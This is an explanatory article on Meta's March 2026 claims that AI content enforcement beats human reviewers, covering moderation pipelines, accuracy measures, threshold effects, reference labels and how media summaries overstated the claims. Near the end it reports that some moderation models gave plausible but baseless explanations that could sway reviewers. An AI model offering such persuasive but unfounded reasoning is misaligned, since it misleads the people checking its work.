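# Meta's March 2026 claims that AI enforcement outperforms human reviewers

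## How does Meta find and judge rule-breaking content?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes rules for what people may post there, called the Community Standards. They forbid scams, terrorist propaganda, impersonation and offers of sexual services, among other things. Enforcing such rules is usually called content moderation. At Meta, software has done most of it for years, while thousands of people judge the cases that software cannot settle. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that newer AI systems would take over more of that judging. It said that in one early test these systems had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. Evaluating this claim requires some knowledge of the existing system and of a few accuracy measures that are easy to confuse.

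### From posting to appeal

When someone posts a photo on Facebook with a caption that offers sex for money in slang, software checks the post. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), which EU law requires, lists the tools. Rate limits cap how fast an account can act, which hampers bots. Matching software compares the photo, text and links with material that Meta has already found to break its rules, and Meta typically removes exact or near-exact copies. If the post doesn't match, classifiers assess it. These are machine-learning models that each estimate how likely content is to break one particular rule.

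A classifier only makes a prediction about a post. A separate program then determines whether to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a review team, as Meta explains in *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Meta wrote in *How We Review Content* (2020) that software decides alone when content is "highly likely to be violating", so that reviewers can spend their time on cases that need expertise. In practice, this means the software acts alone when the classifier's score passes a threshold. With a hypothetical threshold of 0.95, it would remove a post scoring 0.97 before any employee saw it, send a post scoring 0.70 to a reviewer, and leave up a post scoring 0.05.

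Users can report posts that Meta has missed. Meta lets software decide these reports where it can analyse the content, so some may never reach a human reviewer. But people review every formal notice of illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. Software also prioritises posts in the reviewers' queue by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule. Reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, many of them about trivial or plainly innocent posts.

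How many decisions Meta automates depends heavily on the rule. In the first half of 2025, Meta removed 23.8 million items from Facebook in the EU, excluding ads and Marketplace listings, 81% of them automatically. But nearly half of the items were spam, for which the automated share was over 99%. The share was 78% for adult sexual solicitation and sexually explicit language (which Meta counts together), 15% for bullying and harassment, and 11% for violence and incitement. Whether a remark is bullying often depends on how two people know each other, which the post may not show.

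If Meta removes the post, its author can ask for another review, as can a user whose report Meta rejected. Some disputes can then go to the Oversight Board, an outside panel Meta set up to rule on contested decisions. In March 2026, Meta promised that people would still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, but the examples it gave did not include appeals over a single post.

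### Who the reviewers are

Meta's review teams include some Meta employees, who review content as one part of a wider job, and many more people who work for outside contractors. In *People behind our review teams* (2022), Meta said that its partner companies had over 15,000 reviewers and that the teams worked from more than 20 sites. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture as one of these contractors. Meta said in March that it would rely less on them. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the cuts have since gone deep enough that staff speak of "skeleton teams".

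Reviewers often specialise by region and by type of violation. In 2025 Meta had 635 reviewers for German across Facebook and Instagram, 343 for Italian, three for Estonian, one for Maltese and none for Irish. Around 4,600 others worldwide handled content such as nudity, where language hardly matters. A coded offer of sex is harder to assign, because the violation may depend entirely on the choice of words.

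Each reviewer works through a queue of posts. Some posts can be judged at a glance, but others depend on context. *How review teams work* gives the example of a racial slur, which one person may use as an attack and another may reclaim with pride. Reviewers can pass such cases to specialists on Meta's policy and operations staff. An AI system that "beats human reviewers" might therefore be beating a contractor with a long queue or a specialist with time to think, and those are different achievements. The queue also limits the human score, because reviewers cannot catch posts that the system never sends them.

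### Classifiers and large language models

Engineers build a classifier by collecting many examples that people have labelled as breaking or not breaking a rule, then adjusting the model until its scores fit the labels. The classifier is fast and inexpensive to run, but it follows the rule only as well as its examples represent it. When sellers of sex or drugs switch to a new emoji, the classifier may miss it until people have labelled enough new examples to retrain it. A change to the rule causes the same delay.

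A large language model (LLM), by contrast, is trained on enormous quantities of general text, so it may already have learned the slang outside moderation. It can then take the rule as a written instruction. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026), by Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues at the image-sharing company Pinterest, describes such a system. The model receives a post's images, title and other text, together with a description of the policy that specialists have checked. It returns a label, a short reason and a level of confidence. Pinterest uses this to measure how much bad content people see, not to remove posts. Compared with human review alone, labelling took about one fifteenth of the time and cost less than a tenth as much, at similar quality.

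Meta has published less about its own systems. When it announced its new tools in March, it described them only as "more advanced AI systems", and Bloomberg reported the same day that they ran on LLMs. Meta had already begun using LLMs by January 2025 to get a second opinion on some content before acting, according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the new systems can follow context, regional code words, emoji meanings and slang. It also says they cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas the company previously covered around 80 languages.

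There are good reasons to expect an LLM to do better on such material, but they aren't conclusive. Tech Policy Press warns that these models can reproduce and even amplify social biases. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* summarises a Financial Times report that Meta's models also learned from past decisions by human reviewers. A model trained this way can pick up the reviewers' habitual errors along with their skill. Even with a written policy, someone at Meta still has to set the threshold for how confident the model must be before a post comes down.

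### Precision, recall, false positive rate and prevalence

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 100 break a rule and 9,900 do not. A system removes 120 posts, of which 80 break the rule and 40 do not.

Precision is the share of removed items that did break the rules:

precision = rule-breaking items removed ÷ all items removed

Here that is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. Meta estimates its own precision by having people re-check samples of the content it has acted on, as *Precision* describes. The *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the end of the first half of 2026.

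Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system catches:

recall = rule-breaking items removed ÷ all rule-breaking items

In the example it is 80 ÷ 100, or 80%. Recall is much harder to measure than precision because it requires finding what the system missed. Meta has long published a different figure that looks like recall, the proactive rate, which is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. For hate speech, that rate had passed 97% by 2021. But if a company removed 100 rule-breaking posts, 97 of them found before any user reported them, and missed another 900, its proactive rate would be 97% and its recall 10%. Meta acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing".

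The false positive rate is the share of innocent items that the system wrongly removes:

false positive rate = innocent items removed ÷ all innocent items

The 40 wrongful removals are a third of everything removed, but only 0.4% of the 9,900 items that broke no rules (40 ÷ 9,900). Both figures are correct, and a company that wants to sound careful will prefer to report the second.

At a given false positive rate, the share of flagged posts that break no rule grows as violations get rarer. Dobi and colleagues give an example where 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the false positive rate is also 0.1%. In a million posts, 1,000 break the rule. A system that catches all 1,000 also flags 999 of the other posts, so about half of what it flags breaks no rule. They therefore tune their model above all to keep false positives down.

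Prevalence is a measure of what users see, and says nothing directly about what Meta removes:

prevalence = views of rule-breaking content ÷ all views of content

Meta reported a prevalence of 0.07% to 0.08% for adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in the second quarter of 2026, or seven to eight views in every 10,000. *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* compares the measure to testing air for pollutants. Because prevalence counts views, a post seen a million times counts a million times as much as a post seen once.

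High recall therefore doesn't guarantee low prevalence. Suppose ten posts break a rule on a site with 10 million views. Nine of them get 10 views each and the tenth gets 9,910, so prevalence is 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000, or 0.1%. Removing only the nine obscure posts raises recall to 90% but eliminates less than 1% of the harmful views. Speed also matters, because a post that Meta removes after it has gone viral has already added most of its views to the prevalence figure.

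### Moving the threshold

A company can raise recall without improving its technology by lowering the score at which its software removes a post. The invented figures below continue the example of 10,000 posts, 100 of which break the rule.

| Threshold | Rule-breaking posts removed | Rule-breaking posts missed | Innocent posts removed | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
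| 0.95 | 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 0.80 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 67% | 80% | 0.4% |
| 0.50 | 95 | 5 | 285 | 25% | 95% | 2.9% |

Going from the top row to the bottom one nearly doubles the number of rule-breaking posts caught and multiplies wrongful removals by 57. The step from 0.80 to 0.50 catches the last 15 of those posts but also removes 245 innocent ones. The right row depends on the type of content. For child abuse material, a company might accept the bottom row and have people correct the errors on appeal, while for political satire even the top row may be too harsh.

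Matching software has the same problem. Meta gives the example of an image with a misleading headline about public health. A screenshot of that image, with a computer's menu bar across the top, should also be removed. A third image looks almost the same, but two changed words make the headline true. If the software requires a very close match, it misses the screenshot, and if it accepts a loose one, it removes the accurate version. Meta estimates that being "too aggressive" would remove millions of innocent posts.

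This is why the solicitation claim includes both more violations caught and a lower rate of mistakes. A lower threshold alone could increase the number caught. If Meta measured both results on the same posts, they would mean that the new system is better at telling violations from innocent content.

### Who decides what the right answer was

All of these measures need a reference label, the judgement treated as correct. Content moderation has no independent fact to check against, so the label is normally another human opinion. Before launching a new automated tool, Meta runs it without letting it act, records what it would have done and asks human reviewers to check the results. Meta says it compares the decisions of the systems it announced in March with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers' decisions are the reference labels, an AI system can outscore ordinary reviewers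 but not the experienced ones, because every disagreement with them counts as its mistake.

Meta acknowledges that the people who label its precision samples sometimes make mistakes. It may therefore have two people judge an item, and a third break the tie if they disagree. This works well against careless mistakes. If each person is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time. On a hard case, where each person is right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time. Extra votes help little with a post that reasonable people read differently, and at Pinterest the model's false positives were usually borderline posts like this.

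Measured prevalence can also change because reviewers label the same content differently. In late 2025, the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked, both of which affect how they label the samples. Meta also said AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports, so AI would help evaluate enforcement as well as carry it out.

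## What exactly did Meta claim in March 2026?

Meta published its results on two web pages on 19 March 2026. One is a newsroom post. Its first half is about a different product, a support assistant that helps users with tasks such as resetting a password, and its second half is about content enforcement. The other is in the Transparency Center, where Meta posts its rules and enforcement data. That page covers only enforcement and gives most of the same results in slightly different words.

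The newsroom post lists five results from "early tests", followed by a claim about languages. The table splits the fifth result in two because Meta combined a story about one website with a percentage for ads in general. Meta gave no test sizes or test dates for any of these claims, so the last column lists only what else is missing.

| Claim | Unit counted | Comparison | Scope | Also not given |
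|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds and stops 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | Scam attempts per day | What existing review teams had caught | Scams that trick people into giving away login details | What counts as an attempt; how many attempts there are; how many the teams caught |
| Helped cut user reports of the most impersonated celebrities by over 80% | User reports | Presumably an earlier level of reports | The most impersonated celebrities | Which celebrities, and how many; the starting number of reports |
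| Catches twice as much violating content, with a mistake rate over 60% lower | Content caught; rate of mistakes | Meta's review teams | Adult sexual solicitation | What counts as a mistake; the actual rates; which reviewers took part |
| Prevented an account takeover | One account | No measured comparison | One case | How many takeovers the system stops or misses; how many false alarms it raises |
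| Detected a fake sporting goods shop | One website | None | One case | How many such sites the system finds or misses |
| Cut views of ads with scams and other serious violations by 7% | Ad views | Presumably views without the system | Ads, in a broader test of the system that found the fake shop | The starting number of views; how many of the ads were scams |
| Works in languages spoken by 98% of people online | People online | Earlier coverage of around 80 languages | All the results above | Number of languages; accuracy in each |

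### Which results compare AI with people

Meta gave figures comparing AI with its reviewers only for the solicitation result. It wrote that its systems caught "two times more" violating content than the review teams. Strictly, that would mean three times as much, but the phrase is usually read as twice as much. Meta also reported that mistakes fell by more than 60%, but did not define a mistake. It added on its Transparency Center page that the result meant "protecting more people from wrongful enforcement", which suggests that it was counting wrongful removals.

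Meta also mentioned review teams in its scam claim, but it didn't say whether they or the AI performed better. It said no existing team had caught these 5,000 attempts a day. It didn't say how many other attempts the teams were catching, or how many of those the AI would have missed. Meta's claim would still be true if reviewers had been stopping 50,000 other attempts a day.

In March 2026, Meta did not compare the AI with human reviewers on impersonation. It said that the AI stopped "more accounts" from posing as celebrities but gave no baseline, and the 80% figure is a fall in user reports. Three months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) had reported that LLMs outperformed both the company's automation and its human review at detecting celebrity impersonation in one test, but it gave no figures.

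The account takeover is a single case in which the AI detected a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta said that each of these looks harmless on its own to a person reviewing the account. That is plausible, but Meta did not say it had shown the account to any reviewers, and a reviewer who saw all three changes together might also have been suspicious. The fake shop is also a single case, in which the AI detected a real logo alongside unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Meta did not mention reviewers in this case.

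The phrase "early tests" also covers different kinds of evidence. Meta can test a system without letting it remove anything, but users file fewer reports or see fewer bad ads only if the system is acting on the live site. The impersonation and ad figures must therefore come from some kind of live use, while the solicitation figures could have come from live use or from a test in which the system removed nothing. The results come from more than one system. Meta credited the scam result to "one AI solution" and the solicitation result to systems built for that purpose, so success at one task is weak evidence of success at the others.

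### Speed, languages and small differences in wording

Meta repeatedly described the new systems as faster, saying they would catch severe violations "faster and more accurately", respond faster to real-world events and, in the case of solicitation, remove harmful content faster. It gave no time measurements for these claims, and catching twice as many posts doesn't show that any of them came down sooner. The only response time in the newsroom post, "under five seconds", is how long the support assistant typically takes to answer a user.

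Meta gave its old language coverage as a number of languages and its new coverage as a share of people online, so the two can't be compared without knowing how many languages the new systems cover, or what share of people online spoke one of the original 80 or so. Meta said in the newsroom post that the systems can do "all of this" in the new languages, which would include every result in the table. On the Transparency Center page, it said only that they "cover" those languages. It gave no results for any individual language.

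The two pages differ in other ways:

- **Impersonation:** The newsroom figure is "over 80%" and the Transparency Center figure is "80%". The first concerns the most impersonated celebrities, the second "high-profile impersonation" in general. Meta also wrote in the newsroom post that the AI "helped" to reduce reports, but on the other page that the AI reduced them.
- **Solicitation:** "Two times more" than "our review teams" became "over two times more" than "people did".
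- **Results on one page only:** The account takeover and the 7% fall in ad views appear only in the newsroom post.

The difference between 80% and "over 80%" hardly matters. The change from "helped" to "reduced" matters more, because "helped" allows for other causes, such as a change in the number of active impersonators, while "reduced" attributes the whole fall to the AI. The change in scope also matters, because a handful of very famous people could account for most of the reports, and reports about a local politician or a minor musician may not have fallen too.

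### What Meta had said before

Meta had already claimed ten months earlier that AI could outperform its reviewers. In *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), published on 29 May 2025, the company said that it had begun testing LLMs trained on its Community Standards. Early tests suggested that the LLMs could outperform its existing machine-learning models or improve them. Meta said that after further testing it was "beginning to see" LLMs exceed human performance "for select policy areas". It did not name the areas or give any figures.

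Meta was already using LLMs for one narrow task at that point. When a model was highly confident that a post broke no rule, Meta could take the post out of the review queue, which left reviewers more time for posts that probably broke one. If the model is wrong, a harmful post may stay up because no reviewer sees it, which is the opposite of a wrongful removal.

By December 2025, Meta was describing its newer models as more accurate and comprehensive than its current systems. It planned to move to them over the next few years and reduce human review in areas that were easy to automate. The March announcement continued this plan, but Meta now gave figures comparing the models with reviewers and said that outside contractors would lose work.

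### What Meta promised about the rollout

Meta said it would deploy the new systems over "the next few years", and only after seeing them "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement". On its Transparency Center page, Meta set a stricter condition, saying it would move to "AI-first enforcement" only once the technology had done better in all of its tests. Each model would also have to meet accuracy benchmarks before deployment, and Meta would keep checking its performance afterwards. But Meta published neither the benchmarks nor a timetable for each type of violation. Its "current methods" also combine software and people, so a system that outperforms them may not outperform a human reviewer on every kind of post.

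It is unclear how far the rollout had gone. Meta said on its Transparency Center page that it was "experimenting" with the systems, but wrote in its integrity report the same day that it was beginning to deploy them. The statements could both be true if some systems were live and others were still in testing, but Meta did not say which were which.

Meta said it would "reduce our reliance on third-party vendors" but did not name the vendors or say how many jobs would be affected, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's full story. Meta said it would instead strengthen its own workforce, including a specialised global team with expertise in applying its rules. RTÉ's *Meta says AI rollout will reduce reliance on external vendors* also cited a Reuters report from the week before that Meta was planning layoffs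 that could affect at least 20% of its staff. A Meta Ireland spokesperson called the Reuters story speculative.

Meta expected AI to take on repetitive reviews of graphic content and to handle areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing their tactics. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on reports to law enforcement and appeals over disabled accounts. On its Transparency Center page, Meta promised that people would have the final say on those appeals, but in its newsroom post it said only that they would "play a key role". Meta also said that its Community Standards would not change and that users could still report content and appeal removals.

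Finally, Meta promised to keep sharing what it learned, "including both successes and challenges". Days after the announcement, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues called for more specific disclosure in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They urged the company to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), so the public could see how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones.

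### How summaries widened the claims

Some reports stayed close to Meta's text. RTÉ quoted the passages about contractors and human judgement but left out the test results. MediaPost's *Meta To Rely More Heavily On AI For Content Moderation* said Meta would "eventually" rely more on AI. Others broadened the claims, often by dropping only a few words.

The Star's version of the Bloomberg story quotes Meta as saying the new systems "consistently perform better" than its current methods. In Meta's original sentence, the words "once we've seen them" came before that phrase. Without those words, a condition each system had to meet before deployment reads like a result Meta had already obtained.

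San Jose Inside's *Meta Reveals Plan to Replace Human Moderators With AI* opens by saying that the technology outperforms human review teams at detecting fake accounts and sexual solicitation. Meta's announcement supports only the claim about sexual solicitation. It did not compare the technology with human reviewers on fake accounts, and its impersonation result concerned accounts posing as celebrities and other prominent people, a small part of the fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram. The article reprints Meta's five results further down, so readers could compare them with the opening.

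SC Media's *Meta says Meta AI outperforms humans in content moderation and security tasks*, a short summary of an article in The Register, attributes the better performance to the support assistant, which is a separate product. It also says human teams "could not achieve" the daily detection of 5,000 scam attempts. Meta had made the weaker claim that the teams did not catch those attempts. A team might miss a scam only because nobody had asked it to look for that kind.

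The headline of PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* goes further than the article, which quotes Meta's statement that it will "still have people who review content". The article lists the results fairly accurately but omits the lower mistake rate.

Meta said it would work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Even the Oversight Board's co-chairs overstated this claim, writing that Meta was promising to work in 98% of the languages spoken by people online. Because a few languages have a very large number of speakers, a company could reach 98% of people while leaving out most languages. The people left out would speak the smallest languages, and moderation already tends to be weakest for them.

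The investor site Parameter gave the broadest version of the claim, writing in its summary that Meta's AI "detects twice as many violations while cutting human error across platforms". Meta claimed the doubling only for adult sexual solicitation, as Parameter says a few paragraphs later. The 60% figure was the gap between the AI's mistake rate and the reviewers', so it did not mean that people were making fewer errors. The missing scope matters because Meta said in November 2026 that its systems found 10% more violations than people on average, as Dupré reports.

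## What does catching twice as much solicitation with fewer mistakes mean?

The solicitation result is the most impressive in Meta's March announcement because it combines more catches with fewer mistakes. It is hard to interpret, though, because Meta didn't say what it counted as a mistake or whether the AI and the reviewers judged the same posts. Reviewers also disagree with each other about what breaks the solicitation rule.

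### What the rule forbids and allows

Meta's *Adult Sexual Solicitation and Sexually Explicit Language* policy bans offering sex, asking for it or giving contact details for it, whether or not money changes hands. The ban covers escorting, erotic massage, stripping, sex chats, sharing nude pictures and linking to pornographic websites. Meta says it bans these because some of the arrangements may involve trafficking or coercion. The policy also restricts graphic sexual language, except in jokes, satire or swearing.

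Meta still allows plenty of talk about sex. Users can post for education, awareness, news reporting or condemnation, and they can argue for sex workers' rights or about how the law should treat sex work. They can also discuss sexual practices, although Meta shows those posts only to adults.

Many offers are indirect. The magazine Out (2018) quoted a company spokesperson's example of a post in which someone looks for swingers, names a bar and a time, and tells people to wear pink, without mentioning money or a sexual act. Another version of the rule on Meta's website describes indirect solicitation as contact information combined with something suggestive, such as regional slang, a pose or a commonly sexualised emoji. Either part may be harmless alone, and a reviewer who doesn't know the slang will see only a phone number. An LLM that knows the slang could recognise the solicitation.

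Sex workers' posts are difficult for a different reason. A link to a pornographic website breaks the rule, but a link to an adult subscription website only restricts the post to adult viewers. If a sex worker writes about a new law and links to their own page, the right decision depends on which kind of site the page is on and whether the post as a whole reads as an offer.

Reviewers can disagree even about a single photo. In 2021 and 2022, a transgender and non-binary couple in the United States posted two pictures on Instagram showing one or both of them bare-chested with their nipples covered. The captions discussed one partner's upcoming chest surgery and a fundraiser to pay for it. According to the Oversight Board's *Gender identity and nudity* (2023), reviewers cleared the first picture after three user reports, and another reviewer removed it as sexual solicitation after a fourth.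 Reviewers cleared the second picture twice before one removed it. The couple appealed, and reviewers upheld both removals. Meta called them mistakes only after the Board took up the cases.

The reviewers who removed the pictures may have been following instructions. Meta's internal guidance counted a link to a social media profile or a subscription site as an implied offer, and breasts covered by hands or objects as a suggestive pose. Meta admitted to the Oversight Board that this guidance could lead to wrongful removals, for example when a model poses in a way a reviewer finds suggestive and tags the photographer to give credit.

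Sex educators had the same trouble. ACON, an Australian HIV education group, told the Board that Meta had removed its prevention messages and workshop publicity as solicitation. The group had started choosing its words to avoid removal, even when other words would have reached its audience better. The researcher Joanna Williams interviewed twelve sexual health organisations, and nine said Meta's moderation in this area had affected them badly.

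The meaning of the March figures depends on the standard used to score the AI. Removing the model's photo would count as a catch if the people scoring the test followed the internal guidance to the letter, but as a mistake if they asked whether anyone was soliciting sex. Meta may have narrowed its guidance since 2023, as the Board recommended, but it didn't say which standard it used.

### Three readings of "60% fewer mistakes"

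Suppose 200 of 10,000 posts break the rule. Human reviewers catch 80 of them and wrongly remove 20 other posts. The AI catches 160, twice as many. How many posts it wrongly removes depends on what Meta meant by the "rate of mistakes".

| What the mistake rate measures | People | AI, after a 60% fall | Innocent posts the AI removes | AI's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of removals | 20 of 100, or 20% | 8% | About 14 | 92% |
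| False positive rate | 20 of 9,800, or 0.20% | 0.08% | 8 | 95% |
| All errors, including misses | 140 | 56 | 16 | 91% |

If the rate is the share of removals that are wrong, it falls from 20% to 8%. The AI's 160 correct removals are the other 92%, so it removes about 174 posts, 14 of them wrongly. If the rate is the false positive rate, the number of innocent posts removed falls by 60%, from 20 to 8. If the rate covers every error, people made 140 errors (120 misses and 20 wrongful removals) and the AI makes 56. Of those 56, 40 are misses and the other 16 are wrongful removals.

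The number of innocent posts removed falls by 60% if Meta meant the false positive rate, by about 30% if it meant the share of removals that were wrong, and by only 20% if it counted all errors. Total errors can even fall by 60% while wrongful removals rise. If people had wrongly removed only five posts, they would have made 125 errors in total, and a 60% cut would leave the AI with 50. Of those, 40 would be misses and ten would be wrongful removals, twice as many as people made.

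Meta's remark that the result protects people from wrongful enforcement makes it unlikely that it was counting misses. Choosing between the other two readings is harder, because Meta has used both kinds of figure. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta said that about one in ten removals was a mistake, and also that it had wrongly removed less than one in 1,000 pieces of content produced. The integrity report that Meta published on the day of the March announcement uses the phrase "rate of mistakes" directly after a figure for wrongful removals as a share of all content. This is only weak evidence for the more favourable reading, because the phrase in that report describes enforcement across all of Facebook and Instagram. On that reading, wrongful removals in the example would fall from 0.20% to 0.08% of all posts, which again means eight innocent posts.

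### How much solicitation was there to catch?

"Twice as much" is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much the AI missed. If people had caught only ten of the 200 posts and the AI 20, Meta could have made the same claim, even though 180 posts would still be online. Recall would have risen from 5% to 10%, instead of from 40% to 80% as in the first version of the example.

If the AI caught twice as much solicitation as Meta's review teams from the same set of posts, the teams missed at least half of what was there, and Meta has good reason to replace or retrain them. But the AI may have looked at posts that the teams never saw, in which case the result may reflect its capacity more than its judgement.

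The all-errors reading would also set a minimum for the AI's recall. With 20 wrongful removals by people, this reading is possible only if people caught at least 70 of the 200 posts. At 70, they made 150 errors (130 misses and 20 wrongful removals), and a 60% cut leaves the AI with 60. The AI catches 140 posts and misses 60, which accounts for all its errors and leaves no room for wrongful removals. Its recall would therefore be at least 70%. The other two readings allow almost any recall, including the 10% above.

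Meta's regular publications don't make clear what this claim means. The nearest category in its Community Standards Enforcement Report is adult nudity and sexual activity, and that category's page doesn't mention solicitation. Meta credits LLMs with reducing the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook in 2026, but sexual solicitation is a separate violation.

The EU reports have a relevant category, although it combines solicitation with sexually explicit language. These figures come from Meta's (2025) reports for Facebook and Instagram. They cover January to June 2025, before Meta announced the new systems, and exclude ads.

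| EU, January–June 2025 | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Items removed | 645,031 | 214,280 |
| Removed automatically | 503,614 | 101,097 |
| Complaints about removals | 100,417 | 44,338 |
| Items restored after a complaint | 57,963 | 17,618 |

Restored items equal 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram. On Facebook, they equal 58% of complaints in this category, compared with 35% across all rules. These complaint percentages are imprecise because some items restored in this period relate to earlier complaints. A restored post also doesn't always mean the removal was a mistake, and many people never complain. Still, the figures suggest that Meta was making a lot of mistakes about sexual content on Facebook, which would leave a better system plenty of room to improve. They don't measure how much solicitation Meta missed, so nobody can calculate recall from them.

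### Other ways to get the same result

A system can catch twice as much solicitation with a much lower mistake rate without being any better at telling solicitation from innocent posts. For example, the invented classifier used earlier to explain thresholds examined 10,000 posts. At a threshold of 0.80, it correctly removed 80 and wrongly removed 40. At 0.95, it would have correctly removed 50 and wrongly removed five. If its owner ran it at 0.95 on 32,000 similar posts, it would correctly remove 160 and wrongly remove 16. It would catch twice as many violations as it did at 0.80, and the wrong share of its removals would fall from 33% to 9%, a drop of 73%. Both changes would come from examining more posts and using a higher threshold, with the same classifier.

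Raw counts are a poor basis for comparison because Meta's reviewers can't increase their volume in this way. By raw counts, Meta's older software had already outperformed people on Facebook, where it removed 3.6 times as many items as other methods did in the EU figures above. On Instagram, it removed slightly fewer. This split depends largely on which posts Meta lets software decide, so it isn't good evidence that the software understood solicitation better than people on one app and worse on the other.

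That division of labour also makes the reviewers' work harder, since they get the posts that software couldn't settle. If Meta took the reviewers' results from their normal queue but ran the AI on a broader set of posts, the AI would have had easier cases. It could then have caught more and made fewer mistakes, even if the reviewers would have done just as well on the same posts.

The AI may also have had more information than the reviewers. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta researchers, includes a sample LLM prompt with the account's name, biography, stated country, number of followers and recent posts. Such details can decide whether a post is solicitation, because a suggestive photo may be an advertisement if the biography lists prices. The paper doesn't name the three moderation tasks it studied,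 so solicitation may not have been among them. But if the March system had the whole profile and reviewers saw mainly the post, part of its advantage came from the extra information.

The result may also depend on how long reviewers had for each post, which Meta didn't say. Coded offers often take some investigation, and the Oversight Board criticised Meta's nudity rules for requiring "rapid and subjective assessments". An AI that beats hurried reviewers is still useful, since Meta is unlikely to give contractors ten minutes per post. But the result wouldn't show that the AI could beat the same people when they had time to check a profile or look up a slang term.

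Meta chose which results to publish. It said that its models were improving on "several policy areas" but gave a full comparison with people for only one. If a company tests AI on 20 kinds of violation and publishes the best result, that result will usually overstate the typical benefit. It will be better than the others partly because AI suits some rules better and partly because of luck. Meta later reported much smaller average gains, with 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found, so solicitation was probably an unusually good case for the AI.

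### Who supplies the right answers?

Meta didn't say whether the solicitation figures came from its usual pre-launch checks, in which people assess what a new system would have done. Meta says these checks use current content, whereas training uses older examples. Testing on current content is sensible for solicitation because the slang changes quickly.

Meta doesn't say whether the "most experienced reviewers" with whom it compares its AI provided the reference labels or were tested alongside the AI. The AI can't outscore them if they provided the labels. If they were tested too, someone else has to decide who was right when they and the AI disagree.

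Liu and colleagues describe how companies typically produce reference labels for training. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. The experts' labels often need several rounds of correction, each of which adds weeks. Even expert labels therefore start out with errors, and large sets of good labels are expensive, so a test that relies on them may well be small.

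Suppose the experts' labels are right for 90 of 100 difficult posts. An AI that judged all 100 correctly would score only 90%, because the ten wrong labels would count as its errors. A reviewer trained by those experts might repeat eight of their ten errors and make seven others. That reviewer would judge 85 posts correctly but match the labels on 91, and so would score higher than the AI.

Wrong labels can also favour the AI. A model trained on the experts' past decisions might repeat all ten of their errors and make five more. It would be right about 85 posts but score 95%. This is a realistic risk because the paper's training method rewards a model for matching the label, whether or not the label is right. If Meta's experts had learned to treat a tagged photographer as an implied offer, the AI could learn to do the same and be scored as correct.

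If Meta tries to correct the labels by rechecking only the posts on which the AI and the label disagree, the AI's score can rise but never fall. Each corrected label turns an apparent AI error into a success, while the errors that the AI shares with the labels stay hidden. Meta would also need to recheck some posts on which the AI and the label agree, and recheck the reviewers' apparent errors in the same way.

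The people rechecking the labels shouldn't see the AI's explanation before they decide. Liu and colleagues found that some of their models gave plausible, well-organised reasons for the expected answer, but those reasons had no real basis in the content policy. An explanation like that could persuade a tired reviewer that a correct label was wrong.

### What a convincing test would look like

Meta could resolve most of these doubts with one test. The test would use posts from across Facebook and Instagram, including posts that no system or user had flagged. Because solicitation is rare, Meta could add extra posts that a classifier had scored as suspicious, then adjust the results to reflect how common such posts are. The AI and the reviewers would judge the same posts with the same account information. Meta would set the AI's threshold before the test, so that nobody could later choose the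 one that gave the AI the best results.

Specialists would then label the posts without knowing what the AI or the reviewers had decided. They would label posts that both had left up as well as those that either had removed, to show how much both had missed. At least two specialists would judge each post, and Meta would publish how often the specialists disagreed. If they disagreed about a fifth of the posts, for example, a small difference between the AI and the reviewers would mean little.

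Meta would also need to publish the number of correct removals, wrongful removals and misses for both its AI and its human reviewers. Liu and colleagues make such results easier to compare by measuring recall at 90% precision. They adjust the threshold until nine in ten removals are correct, then measure what share of violations the system catches. On one task, they asked the model to give a first answer, consider specific evidence and then answer again. Using the final answer raised recall at that precision from 5% to 59%. If Meta had shown that its AI and its reviewers were equally precise, the claim that the AI caught twice as much would be much easier to interpret.

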